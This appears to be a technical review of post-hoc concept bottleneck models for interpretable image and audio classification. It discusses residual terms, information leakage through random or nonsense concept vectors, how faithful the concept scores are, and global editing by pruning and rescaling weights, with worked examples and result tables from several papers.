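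Agreement between the two models is also limited evidence that the residual matters little, because both can choose "goldfinch" while the residual supplies most of the total. Confidence can change only slightly even when the residual contributes a lot, because it levels off near 1. In a two-class problem, a lead of 6 between the totals gives a probability of 0.998, and doubling the lead to 12 raises it by less than 0.003. A more direct test would report what share of the winning class's lead comes from the concept part. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that the residual may dominate when the bank is insufficient, and suggest that future work limit it explicitly.

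Later research treats this as a general problem. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses the term "concept sidechannel model" for any design that predicts the class from the concepts plus some additional information, which includes PCBM-h. Tapli and colleagues object that such channels undermine the interpretability the bottleneck was meant to provide, and instead use a linear probe as a teacher. Their final layer takes only the concept scores as input, but it learns from both the correct labels and the probe's class totals. This can help training find better concept weights, but it can't supply information that the scores lack.

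Another difficulty with PCBM-h is that correcting a concept score for one image does not change the residual. In the lake example, changing the "water" score from 1.5 to 0 removes 3 from the total for "waterbird", but the residual is still computed from the unchanged embedding and may carry the same evidence. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the residual and the concepts together as one multivariate normal distribution, so correcting a concept also shifts the residual, according to how strongly the two are correlated. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, raising the concept by 1 raises the expected residual by 0.6.

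### Comparison with a trained bottleneck

Yuksekgonul and colleagues could train the original kind of concept bottleneck only on CUB, because the other five datasets had no concept labels for their training images. They gave both the original and post-hoc bottlenecks the same frozen ResNet-18, the same 112 concepts and a linear final layer.

| Model on CUB | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original ResNet-18 | 0.612 |
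| PCBM | 0.588 |
| PCBM-h | 0.610 |
| Trained bottleneck, same frozen backbone | 0.629 |

The trained bottleneck was the most accurate, ahead of the original network, and beat the PCBM by 4.1 points. But it required 112 annotations for every training image. A PCBM that learns each of its 112 vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative images needs 11,200 annotations in total, the same number as labeling 100 images completely. When the researchers reduced the number of labeled images, the trained bottleneck needed about 20 times as many annotations as the PCBM to reach similar accuracy. That is about 224,000 annotations, or complete labels for about 2,000 images.

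That ratio applies when people label each image separately. Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same labels, so an expert could provide them in a table of 200 × 112 = 22,400 entries, only twice the PCBM's count. The saving is more convincing for tasks like classifying skin lesions, where two images with the same diagnosis can show different signs.

The comparison also leaves out the trained design's main strength, its ability to change the backbone. Koh and colleagues reached 80.1% on CUB by training the whole network together with its concept layer, though they used a different backbone.

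### The 2024 replication and a test on sound

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the original PCBM experiments for *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), writing code for the parts missing from the original release. They concluded that, generally, a PCBM preserves the original model's performance and doesn't need a labeled concept dataset, as claimed. They could not reproduce the claimed benefits of editing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues now recommend the study on their code page.

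In their replication, Midavaine and colleagues also tried the method on sound. They used AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP's shared space to audio, and took text concepts from the AudioSet ontology (a hierarchy of sound categories) and from the two datasets they tested. These were UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise such as sirens and drilling, and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds.

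| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM, text concepts | 0.558 | 0.280 |
| PCBM-h, text concepts | 0.603 | 0.280 |
| PCBM, labeled concepts | 0.411 | 0.400 |
| PCBM-h, labeled concepts | 0.462 | 0.410 |

On UrbanSound8K, using text concepts loses a moderate amount of accuracy, and the residual recovers almost all of it, as with images. On ESC-50, using text concepts loses 39 points, and the residual recovers none of them. With labeled concepts, the residual adds little accuracy on either dataset.

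A lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. If the original model applies a linear layer to the same embedding, some setting of the residual would reproduce its 0.670. Training did not reach that setting, perhaps because of the penalty on R or too few training steps. A hybrid can always match a linear probe in principle, but a particular training run may not. Midavaine and colleagues conclude that PCBMs may work for audio, and the evidence supports this for one of the two datasets.

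### How readable the classifier is

Yuksekgonul and colleagues illustrate their models by listing the three concepts with the largest weights for each class. For a rose, these are "flower", "thorns" and "red". For a benign lesion, they are typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules, which agrees with medical knowledge. They caution that a weight may not reflect the causal effect of its concept.

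Bénard and colleagues cite the replication for a count of about 500 nonzero weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier, or about 50 for each of the ten classes. This is at least a quarter of the weights that a bank of about 200 concepts allows, despite a penalty designed to remove them. A list of a class's top three concepts is easy to read, but it leaves out about 47 terms of the sum, and these can together outweigh the three listed. For example, if each of the top three added 1 to the total and each of the others added 0.1, the listed concepts would contribute 3 and the omitted ones 4.7.

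Srivastava and colleagues proposed reporting the average number of nonzero weights per class, which they call the Number of Effective Concepts. They compare methods at the same value because a model allowed more concepts is usually more accurate. At five concepts per class, their method was between 4.27% and 51.09% more accurate than its competitors. Averaged over several limits on the number of concepts, the advantage was between 0.45% and 29.78%. Reporting accuracy without the number of concepts can therefore understate the differences between methods.

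Bénard and colleagues measured how such a limit affects an ordinary linear layer. They used the PCBM objective with α = 0.99 and increased the penalty until each class had an average of three, five or ten concepts. The backbone was CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is much stronger than the ResNet-50 in the original PCBM experiments. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. The last column shows their own method, the Hoeffding concept bottleneck, which replaces the straight-line effect of each concept with a curve derived from gradient-boosted trees.

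| Dataset (number of classes) | Linear, 3 concepts | Linear, 5 concepts | Linear, 10 concepts | Hoeffding, 5 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds (2) | 0.542 | 0.575 | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| xView, objects seen from above (3) | 0.689 | 0.906 | 0.959 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images (10) | 0.742 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.864 |
| RESISC45, satellite images (45) | 0.673 | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
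| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.642 | 0.728 | 0.773 | 0.722 |
| CUB (200) | 0.294 | 0.441 | 0.645 | 0.404 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 0.275 | 0.412 | 0.621 | 0.605 |

On CIFAR-10, five concepts per class are enough for 95.1% accuracy, so the 50 in the earlier model were probably more than the task needed with a good backbone. The loss is larger on tasks with many similar classes. On ImageNet, a linear layer with ten concepts per class reached 62.1%, while the linear probe that Gong and colleagues trained on the same type of backbone reached 83.90%. The gap on CUB is similar, at 64.5% against 84.54%. A few words can distinguish a frog from a truck, but a sparrow shares most of its describable features with other sparrows. The low results on Waterbirds come instead from its test images, which break the link between birds and backgrounds that holds in training.

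With five concepts per class, curves helped most on ImageNet, where they raised accuracy from 41.2% to 60.5%. On CIFAR-100 and CUB, which also have many classes, curves did slightly worse than straight lines. Bénard and colleagues attribute the CUB result to the dataset having only about 30 training images per species.

A short list of concepts can also contain strange choices. In the CIFAR-10 model with ten concepts per class, the linear layer counted "ratline" (a rope step in a ship's rigging), "uropygial gland" (an oil gland in birds), "horse's foot" and "feline" in favor of "frog". Bénard and colleagues attribute such choices to fitting a linear model to a nonlinear relation. In a simulation, they made a class total depend on only one concept. The total stayed at zero while the concept score was below 0.5 and rose steadily above that. A linear model with this concept alone explained about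 80% of the variation in the total. They then added a second concept that was active only when the first was below 0.5 and had no influence on the class. The linear model now explained 94%, because a positive weight on the second concept offsets the error that the straight line makes at low scores. Someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the second concept counts toward the class.

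They found the same behavior on real images. For every concept in the bank, they added a degraded copy, made by capping the concept's highest scores and adding noise. At five concepts per class, 35% to 78% of the concepts the linear layer selected were these copies, depending on the dataset. For the Hoeffding version, the share was 0% to 24%.

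## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

If a concept bottleneck classifies well because its scores track real concepts, replacing the concept vectors with random ones should ruin its accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried this in 2026 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the CUB birds and Elements, the synthetic dataset of colored and textured shapes. They drew the numbers in each vector from a normal distribution, rescaled the vector to length one and trained only the sparse linear layer on the resulting scores. They still reached high accuracy, as Midavaine and colleagues had with a similar setup in their replication.

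Accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached the accuracy of the backbone with no bottleneck. Banks of real concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than random banks of the same size.

### How a classifier can use meaningless scores

A random concept score still measures the embedding, and enough scores determine the embedding completely. For example, the lake photograph's embedding is (3, 4), and its dot products with two arbitrary vectors, (1, −1) and (3, −1), are −1 and 5. Anyone who knows the vectors can solve x − y = −1 and 3x − y = 5 to recover x = 3 and y = 4.

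The classifier can do this and classify in a single step. In the earlier example, "waterbird" had the class direction (1.5, 0.5), which gave this photograph a total of 6.5. Weights of −1.5 and 1 on the two random scores give −1.5 × (−1) + 1 × 5 = 6.5. They also give the same total as the class direction for every other photograph, because −1.5 × (1, −1) + 1 × (3, −1) = (1.5, 0.5). Naming the two random vectors "water" and "lake" would not change these totals.

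A real embedding can have 2,048 numbers, but Schmalwasser and colleagues prove under four assumptions that recovering it may take far fewer random vectors than that.

1. Every embedding a lies in a flat subspace with m dimensions. It can then be written as a = Uz, where the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length one and z holds m coordinates.
2. The original decision layer is linear, with weight matrix W.
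3. The random vectors form the rows of a matrix P, and there are at least m of them.
4. If the model applies a function σ to the scores, that function has an inverse. A PCBM applies none.

The scores are then c = σ(PUz). Because P is random, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so a matrix (PU)† exists that undoes PU. This gives

a = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(c)

A classifier that rebuilds the embedding a in this way and multiplies it by W makes the same predictions as the original network on every image. Without σ, the two operations combine into one matrix, WU(PU)†, which an ordinary linear layer can represent. If the embeddings vary in only 50 directions, 50 random vectors are enough. The earlier proof by Srivastava and colleagues needed about as many vectors as the embedding has dimensions.

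Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface instead of in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections. It guarantees that K random vectors preserve every distance on the surface to within a fraction ε, with probability 1 − p, if K is on the order of

m log(dVR/(τε)) log(1/p) / ε²

Here m is the dimension of the surface, d is the length of the embedding, V is the surface's volume, R describes how regularly a set of points can cover it, and 1/τ limits how sharply it bends. The required number of vectors grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Undoing the projection on a curved surface may take a nonlinear classifier, so the theorem does not fully explain why a linear layer succeeds. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embedding from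 the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added vectors, which helps explain the linear layer's success.

Researchers call it information leakage when concept scores carry information about the class that is not part of the concepts they are named after. If the concept vectors are random, all of the useful information in the scores is leakage.

### Roman law, random strings and the linearity problem

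Tapli and colleagues ran a similar test with words. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they built one vocabulary from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, with entries such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate", and another from 2,500 random strings such as "gsankm". A bottleneck with a linear concept layer classified more than 85% of images correctly using either vocabulary, compared with 87.96% using sensible concepts from GPT-3.

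The vocabulary has 2,500 strings and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the two linear layers together can match any linear probe on the embedding. The choice of strings therefore affects the explanation but hardly affects the prediction.

The nonlinear concept layer has two linear stages with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For this test, the layer learned its similarity scores from SAIL, a vision-language model. With this layer, accuracy with sensible concepts fell to 82.27%, and using a linear probe as a teacher brought it back to about 85.5%. Accuracy with random strings was roughly 25 points lower than with sensible concepts, so the choice of words now mattered.

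Even after a drop of 25 points, accuracy is still about 60% on a task where guessing would give 1%. The similarity between an image and "gsankm" has no useful meaning, but it varies from class to class, and 2,500 such numbers together contain a lot of information about the image. The reconstruction argument also holds for a nonlinear function if it has an inverse. The nonlinear layer therefore reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it. Tapli and colleagues call for further leakage tests on the models that learned from a probe.

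They also propose a way to check a vocabulary before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest standardized scores, turn them into probabilities p₁, …, p₁₀₀ with the softmax function and compute the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 concepts score equally and falls when a few stand out. With SAIL, the average on the ImageNet subset was 3.66 for sensible concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, the averages for sensible concepts and Roman law were almost identical, at 4.479 and 4.480. On the bird photographs, CLIP's entropy was lower, and therefore better, for Roman law (4.42) than for the real bird attributes (4.46). Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear across all models, but their figures do not support this for CLIP, the usual choice for text-based concept banks.

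### Testing concept scores against known answers

Tests with random vectors and nonsense words show what a classifier can do without concepts, but not whether real concept scores are right. Checking that requires images with known concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores faithful if they predict the true concepts with the smallest possible error on images from the task. They measured this on Elements, where the shape, color and texture of every object are known.

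The backbone had learned from images with several objects, while the task was to sort images of a single object into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". The researchers learned the concept vectors from four sets of images and then tried two classifiers on the scores. One was the usual trained layer. The other applied the true rule, which assigns an image to "red striped square" if its object is red, striped and square. This second classifier isn't trained on the scores, so it cannot compensate for bad ones.

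| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on similar images | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
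| Abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The trained classifier was perfect in every row. In the last row, a developer who checked the concepts on held-out abstract patterns would see 98% accuracy and then a perfect classifier. But the concept scores were so poor on the task itself that the true rule, applied to them, was right only 21% of the time. Even the 0.77 overstates how well the detectors work, since an image of one object lacks most of the concepts in the bank and a detector that always answered "absent" would often be right.

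The second row has the lowest concept accuracy in the table, yet the true rule works almost perfectly. The vectors were nearly parallel to the reference vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. Probably, the directions were right but the cutoffs between "present" and "absent", learned on images full of objects, were wrong for images with only one. A ranking-based measure, such as AUROC, would not penalize this.

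The first row also shows that concept scores can be faithful and still leak information. Concept accuracy was perfect, yet leakage was 0.56 for the trained classifier, on a measure where zero means none. This can happen because a score contains more information than a yes or no. Two images can both count as "red" while their exact scores differ in a way that depends on shape, and the classifier can use that difference.

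These experiments used a small five-layer network with the bottleneck after its third layer, whereas a typical PCBM uses the final embedding of a much larger network. They show that a model can classify perfectly even when its concept scores are bad, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Concept images from a different domain

The failure with abstract patterns is an example of domain shift. "Striped" means the same thing in a fabric pattern and on a small shape, but the two kinds of images lie in different parts of the embedding space, and a boundary that works in one part may fail in the other. The same failure could occur when PCBMs apply Broden concepts to other photographs.

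Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

task error ≤ error on the concept images + ½D + sampling term + λ

D measures how different the two sets of images are in embedding space. The sampling term shrinks with more data. The term λ is the lowest combined error a single concept vector could reach on both sets, and it is treated as negligible because the concept keeps its meaning.

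To estimate D, they train a domain discriminator, a linear classifier that tries to tell the embeddings of concept images from those of task images. If its error rate is e, then

D ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

A discriminator that guesses at random has an error rate of 0.5, which gives D = 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives D = 1.6, and a perfect discriminator gives D = 2. The estimate requires no concept labels for the task, so anyone with a PCBM can compute it.

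D had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual difference in concept error across all pairings of the four Elements image sets. These included each set paired with itself, where both numbers are close to zero, which helps to produce a high correlation. For Broden and CUB, after matching concepts such as "beak" and "bill", the correlation was above 0.85. In that test, the images with a concept came from one dataset and those without it from the other. A concept classifier could therefore do well on its own training data just by recognizing the dataset, which may exaggerate the damage from domain shift.

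The bound is weak because a perfect discriminator makes ½D equal to 1, which allows any error rate. The case for using the discriminator rests on the observed correlations. The discriminator can also react to differences that don't matter for a given concept, such as image sharpness or background color. A low value of D is therefore reassuring, while a high value is a reason to collect some labeled images from the task and check.

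### Systematic mistakes in machine-made labels

Some post-hoc bottlenecks avoid domain shift by having a vision-language model label the task's own images. Label-free CBM uses CLIP's similarity scores as labels, and VLG-CBM uses detections from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. The concept layer then learns to reproduce these labels, including their mistakes.

Whether the mistakes matter depends on their pattern. Let c* be the true label of an image, c̃ the machine-made label and ĉ the prediction of a linear concept layer that fits the machine-made labels as well as possible. At the best fit, the remaining errors have no linear relation to the embedding f, so the average of (ĉ − c̃)f is zero. The slope of the loss on the true labels is proportional to the average of (ĉ − c*)f, which splits into two parts:

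average of (ĉ − c*)f = average of (ĉ − c̃)f + average of (c̃ − c*)f

The first part is zero, which leaves only the label errors multiplied by the embedding. The layer is therefore faithful if the labels are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to anything in the embedding. Suppose a detector labels every image that contains water as "boat". Its errors then depend on water, so the concept layer's "boat" score will partly measure water.

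Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements as well.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, another image model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

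The random noise did almost no harm, because random flips pull every score toward the middle without moving the boundary between "present" and "absent". The labels from CLIP and DINOv3 gave far worse concepts, although they agreed with the fitted layer more often than the noisy labels did. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and often missed shapes on a white background. With its labels, the true rule gave the right class 4% of the time, barely better than guessing among 36 classes, even though average concept accuracy was 85%.

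The researchers propose measuring systematic error by correlating a concept's label errors with each number in the embedding. Random noise produced significant correlations no more often than expected by chance. All three models produced many, both on Elements and on the first 50 concepts of CUB, so the problem is not limited to synthetic images.

The measure is less convincing for choosing between models. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO because its average was the lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the true rule did worst with Grounding DINO's labels and best with DINOv3's. Computing the correlation also requires the true concept labels, and anyone who has those can measure concept accuracy directly.

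Comparing concept vectors also doesn't reliably show whether a model recognizes the concepts. The model that learned from noisy labels recognized concepts with 98% accuracy, but its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with the reference vectors.

### Are the important concepts in the picture?

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) rebuilt the PCBM for CUB, a dataset of real photographs, and used the dataset's labels to check whether the concepts behind each prediction were present. They ranked the concepts in three ways.

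| Ranking by | Top concept present | Top five concepts present, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept score | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Concept weight | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Score × weight | 49.3% | 41.2% |

Aysel and colleagues emphasize the last row because a concept adds its score times its weight to the class total. The most important concept was present in only about half of the images (55.4% of those the model classified correctly). For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

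This result is less damning than it looks, because concept scores can be negative. If the photograph has a strongly negative score for "white throat" and the weight toward "American redstart" is also negative, their product is positive. The absence of a white throat then sensibly counts in favor of the redstart, but the test treats it as a mistake. The 84.3% for the highest concept scores suggests that many of the failures may be of this kind. A user who sees only the words "white throat" would still misunderstand the prediction, so an explanation should show the sign of the score along with the concept.

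Aysel and colleagues also compared each concept's weights across the 200 species with human labels. For "black eye", the cosine similarity was −0.63, where they expected a value near 1. But adding the same amount to a concept's weight for every species leaves predictions unchanged, because they depend only on differences between class totals. A negative value is therefore not very informative for a feature that most species share, such as black eyes.

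### Do the scores respond to the right part of the picture?

A score for "grey leg" should depend on the leg. To test this, Aysel and colleagues took the grid of features that the ResNet averages into its embedding. They multiplied the features in each grid cell by the concept vector, which gives a map of where the score comes from. For the 89 of 112 concepts where the test was possible, they checked whether the brightest region of the map contained the center of the correct body part.

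| Share of the image in the region | Right body part inside, top concept | Expected for a randomly placed region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps were only slightly better than random placement. Since birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, a fixed region in the center might do just as well. The map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and the map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg. Midavaine and colleagues likewise report that PCBM maps highlight the entire object instead of the specific part.

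A concept score may not measure the concept it is named for, even when every training image is labeled with concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied three saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, to ordinary concept bottlenecks trained on CUB. The maps consistently highlighted areas outside the named concept, even when the model predicted the concept correctly.

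Saliency maps are themselves weak evidence. Kim and colleagues showed them to 50 people and asked which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They chose correctly 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an earlier test in which many methods produced sensible-looking maps for a network trained only on random labels.

The grid maps of Aysel and colleagues avoid part of this problem. The embedding is the average of the grid cells, so the average of the map equals the concept score, up to a constant factor, and the map breaks the score down exactly. But the features in each cell depend on a large part of the photograph, so a cell over the bird's body can contain information about its legs. A map that highlights the wrong place therefore makes it doubtful that the score depends on the leg, but does not rule it out. Covering the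 leg or changing its color, then checking whether the score changes, would be a more decisive test.

Aysel and colleagues suggest that natural correlations between features cause much of the problem. A network can give "hooves" a high score based on the rest of a cow, even when its feet aren't visible. That score is right for most cows, but "hooves" is a misleading explanation of how the network classified a photograph of a cow standing in tall grass.

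### Concept quality when a vision-language model supplies the labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares bottlenecks that use vision-language models with one trained on expert labels. All use the same human-written list of concepts. One tested method, LaBo, applies a linear layer directly to CLIP's similarity scores, and the paper treats it as equivalent in this respect to a PCBM with text concepts.

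The three tasks were finding a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d), classifying the gender of celebrities (CelebA) and identifying birds (CUB). In each cell, the first number is the F1 score for the class and the second measures how well the concept scores match the true concepts.

| Task | Expert labels | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
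| Shapes3d | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| CUB | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CelebA, all three methods classified images slightly better than the expert-trained model but did much worse on concepts. On CUB, label-free CBM nearly matched the expert-trained model's class score but did far worse on concepts. Debole and colleagues call the concept measure the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. If so, averages of 0.25 would mean that the concept scores usually rank images backward, which is implausible. The numbers look more like the area under a precision-recall curve, so they are safer for comparing methods than for judging any one of them.

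The exception is VLG-CBM on CUB, where the detector's labels were accurate. When Grounding DINO marked a bird concept as present, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 90% of the concepts that were there. On Shapes3d, it was right only 18% of the time when it marked a concept as present, so whether its labels are useful depends on the task.

Debole and colleagues also measured leakage. They sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the class and trained two simple classifiers on the first concept, then on the first two, and so on. One classifier used the true concept values and the other used the model's scores. If the scores predict the class better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about the class. On CelebA, the resulting leakage measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for label-free CBM and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. It was 0.41 for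 the expert-trained model, mostly because of a few concepts such as "big lips" and "bald". Expert labels thus improve concept accuracy without preventing leakage. Across 75 trained models, those that predicted the class better also tended to leak more (rank correlation 0.64).

LaBo's low score on CUB fits the random-vector result. Its F1 score was 0.27 with the 112 human-written concepts, whereas the original version, which uses thousands of phrases, reached 81% accuracy. The comparison is loose because the backbones differ, but Debole and colleagues also suspect that larger vocabularies help by preserving more information about the class.

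Directions that are named after they are found can be given names that don't fit. The Discover-then-Name CBM finds directions in CLIP's embedding space with a sparse autoencoder, then assigns each one the closest word. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025), a replication, found that many active directions did not match their assigned concepts. A better matching method produced concepts that people found easier to interpret, but it slightly reduced accuracy.

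### What to measure instead of class accuracy

The success of random vectors doesn't show that "stripes" is meaningless. On Elements, vectors learned from task images gave perfect concepts and vectors learned from abstract patterns gave poor ones, but both supported a perfect classifier. Class accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against the concepts.

Random vectors would probably do worse if each class could use only a few of them. Rebuilding an embedding generally takes many random scores, while a few well-chosen concepts can be enough for an easy class. Comparing real and random banks at five concepts per class would therefore be more informative than comparing them at full size. Even then, a real bank could do better because its vectors suit the task, even if their names are wrong.

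The most direct evidence is how well each score detects its concept in labeled images from the task. Each concept needs a few dozen images that contain it and a few dozen that don't, and the concepts with the largest weights should be tested first. AUROC, or precision and recall, is a better measure than accuracy because most concepts are absent from most images. The test set should also include images that separate the concept from what it usually appears with, such as water without a waterbird or a cow whose hooves are hidden. Otherwise, a score that responds to the whole object can pass. If the correct rule from concepts to classes is known, applying it to the scores will reveal errors that a trained classifier would hide.

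Accurate concept scores can still leak information, so leakage needs a separate test. Besides the method of Debole and colleagues, a simple test is to replace each score with a yes or no and retrain the classifier. The loss in accuracy shows how much the model relied on finer differences in the scores, although some of these may be legitimate, such as how much of a bird is yellow. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes the Minimal CBM to prevent leakage during training. An ordinary concept bottleneck learns to predict each concept from its assigned part of the representation. A Minimal CBM also learns to predict that part from the concept alone, which discourages the part from encoding anything else. A PCBM with fixed concept vectors has no such training step, so its developers can measure leakage but cannot remove it through training without replacing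 the concept layer.

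## How are concept weights edited, and did the gains replicate?

A user can edit a concept bottleneck by changing either the concept scores of one image or the concept weights that the classifier applies to every image. Suppose the weights for the class "table" are 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood". The "dog" weight is high because the tables in the training photographs usually had a dog nearby. A photograph of a stove with a shaggy rug in front of it gets a "dog" score of 1, and the model classifies the photograph as a table. The user can correct the "dog" score to 0, which lowers the total for "table" by 3.

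If there is a dog in front of the stove, the score is right and the mistake comes from the weight of 3. The model will repeat the mistake on similar photographs until someone changes that weight.

### Local corrections and global edits

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the first kind of change a local intervention and the second a global edit. Correcting the score of concept i from pᵢ to pᵢ′ changes the total for class k by

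w_kᵢ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ)

This happens for every class that has a weight on the concept, but only for one image. Setting the weight w_kᵢ to zero changes only class k's total, by −w_kᵢpᵢ for every image.

Local corrections are harder in a post-hoc bottleneck than in the original design, because the scores have no fixed value that means "absent". If CLIP gives typical photographs without dogs a "dog" score of 0.15, changing a wrong score to 0.15 makes more sense than changing it to 0. The user also has to correct related concepts one at a time, since lowering the "dog" score for the stove photograph may leave "fur" and "tail" too high.

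Post-hoc stochastic bottlenecks, developed in 2025 and 2026, address this second difficulty. They add a small module to a trained concept bottleneck, without retraining the backbone, to predict how the concepts vary together. When a user corrects one score, the expected values of the others change too, as the residual does in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. In tests on real data, these models were at least as accurate as ordinary bottlenecks before any correction and much more accurate afterward. But corrections don't change the concept weights, so a model that has learned to associate tables with dogs will still do so on the next image.

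### Pruning and rescaling

The simplest global edit is pruning. For "table", it changes the weights from 3, 2 and 1 to 0, 2 and 1. The weights now add up to 3 instead of 6, while those of the other classes are unchanged, so "table" is at a disadvantage even on photographs of tables.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also tested a version that rescales the remaining weights. If P is the set of pruned weights and R the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

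w̃ᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + ‖w_P‖₁/‖w_R‖₁)

Here the factor is 1 + 3/3 = 2, so "legs" goes from 2 to 4 and "wood" from 1 to 2. The weights again add up to 6. In the experiments, both edits applied only to positive weights.

Whether rescaling helps depends on the other classes. The table below shows how both edits affect three invented photographs. The photograph of a bare table scores 0.1 on "dog", 1 on "legs" and 1 on "wood". On the same three concepts, the photograph of a stove with a dog scores 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the photograph of a stove beside wooden chairs scores 0, 1 and 0.8. The model chooses the class with the higher total.

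| Photograph | "Stove" total | "Table" total, unedited | "Table", pruned | "Table", pruned and rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare table | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Stove with a dog | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Stove beside wooden chairs | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The unedited model misclassifies the photograph of a stove with a dog. Pruning fixes that error, but the model then misclassifies the bare table, whose small "dog" score had been just enough to make "table" the top class. After rescaling, the model classifies the bare table correctly but mistakes the stove beside wooden chairs for a table. All three versions classify two of the three photographs correctly, but someone who tested only photographs of tables would conclude that pruning made the model worse and rescaling repaired it.

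Neither edit changes the other classes' weights for "dog". If "stove" had a weight of −1 for "dog", a dog in the image would still lower the score for "stove" and so favor "table" over "stove".

### The controlled experiment

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the edits on real photographs from MetaShift, a dataset that groups images by the objects that appear together. Each model had to tell five classes apart, such as airplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards, and one of the five was biased. In one scenario, every table in the training images appeared with a dog, while the tables in the test images appeared with a cat. The researchers knew which concept was spurious, so they pruned only "dog" for the class "table". As an upper reference point, they also fine-tuned the model on some images from the test setting and tested it on others.

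| Class, with its companion in training → in testing | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed, dog → cat | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.920 |
| Bed, cat → dog | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.940 |
| Table, dog → cat | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| Table, cat → dog | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Table, books → dog | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
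| Table, books → cat | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| Car, dog → cat | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.744 | 0.949 |
| Car, cat → dog | 0.620 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Cow, dog → cat | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| Keyboard, dog → cat | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.940 |
| Published average | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |

Pruning with rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning and used no images from the training or test setting. Pruning alone achieved much less. The ten pruning results in the table average 0.677, so the gain was closer to two percentage points than to the published three.

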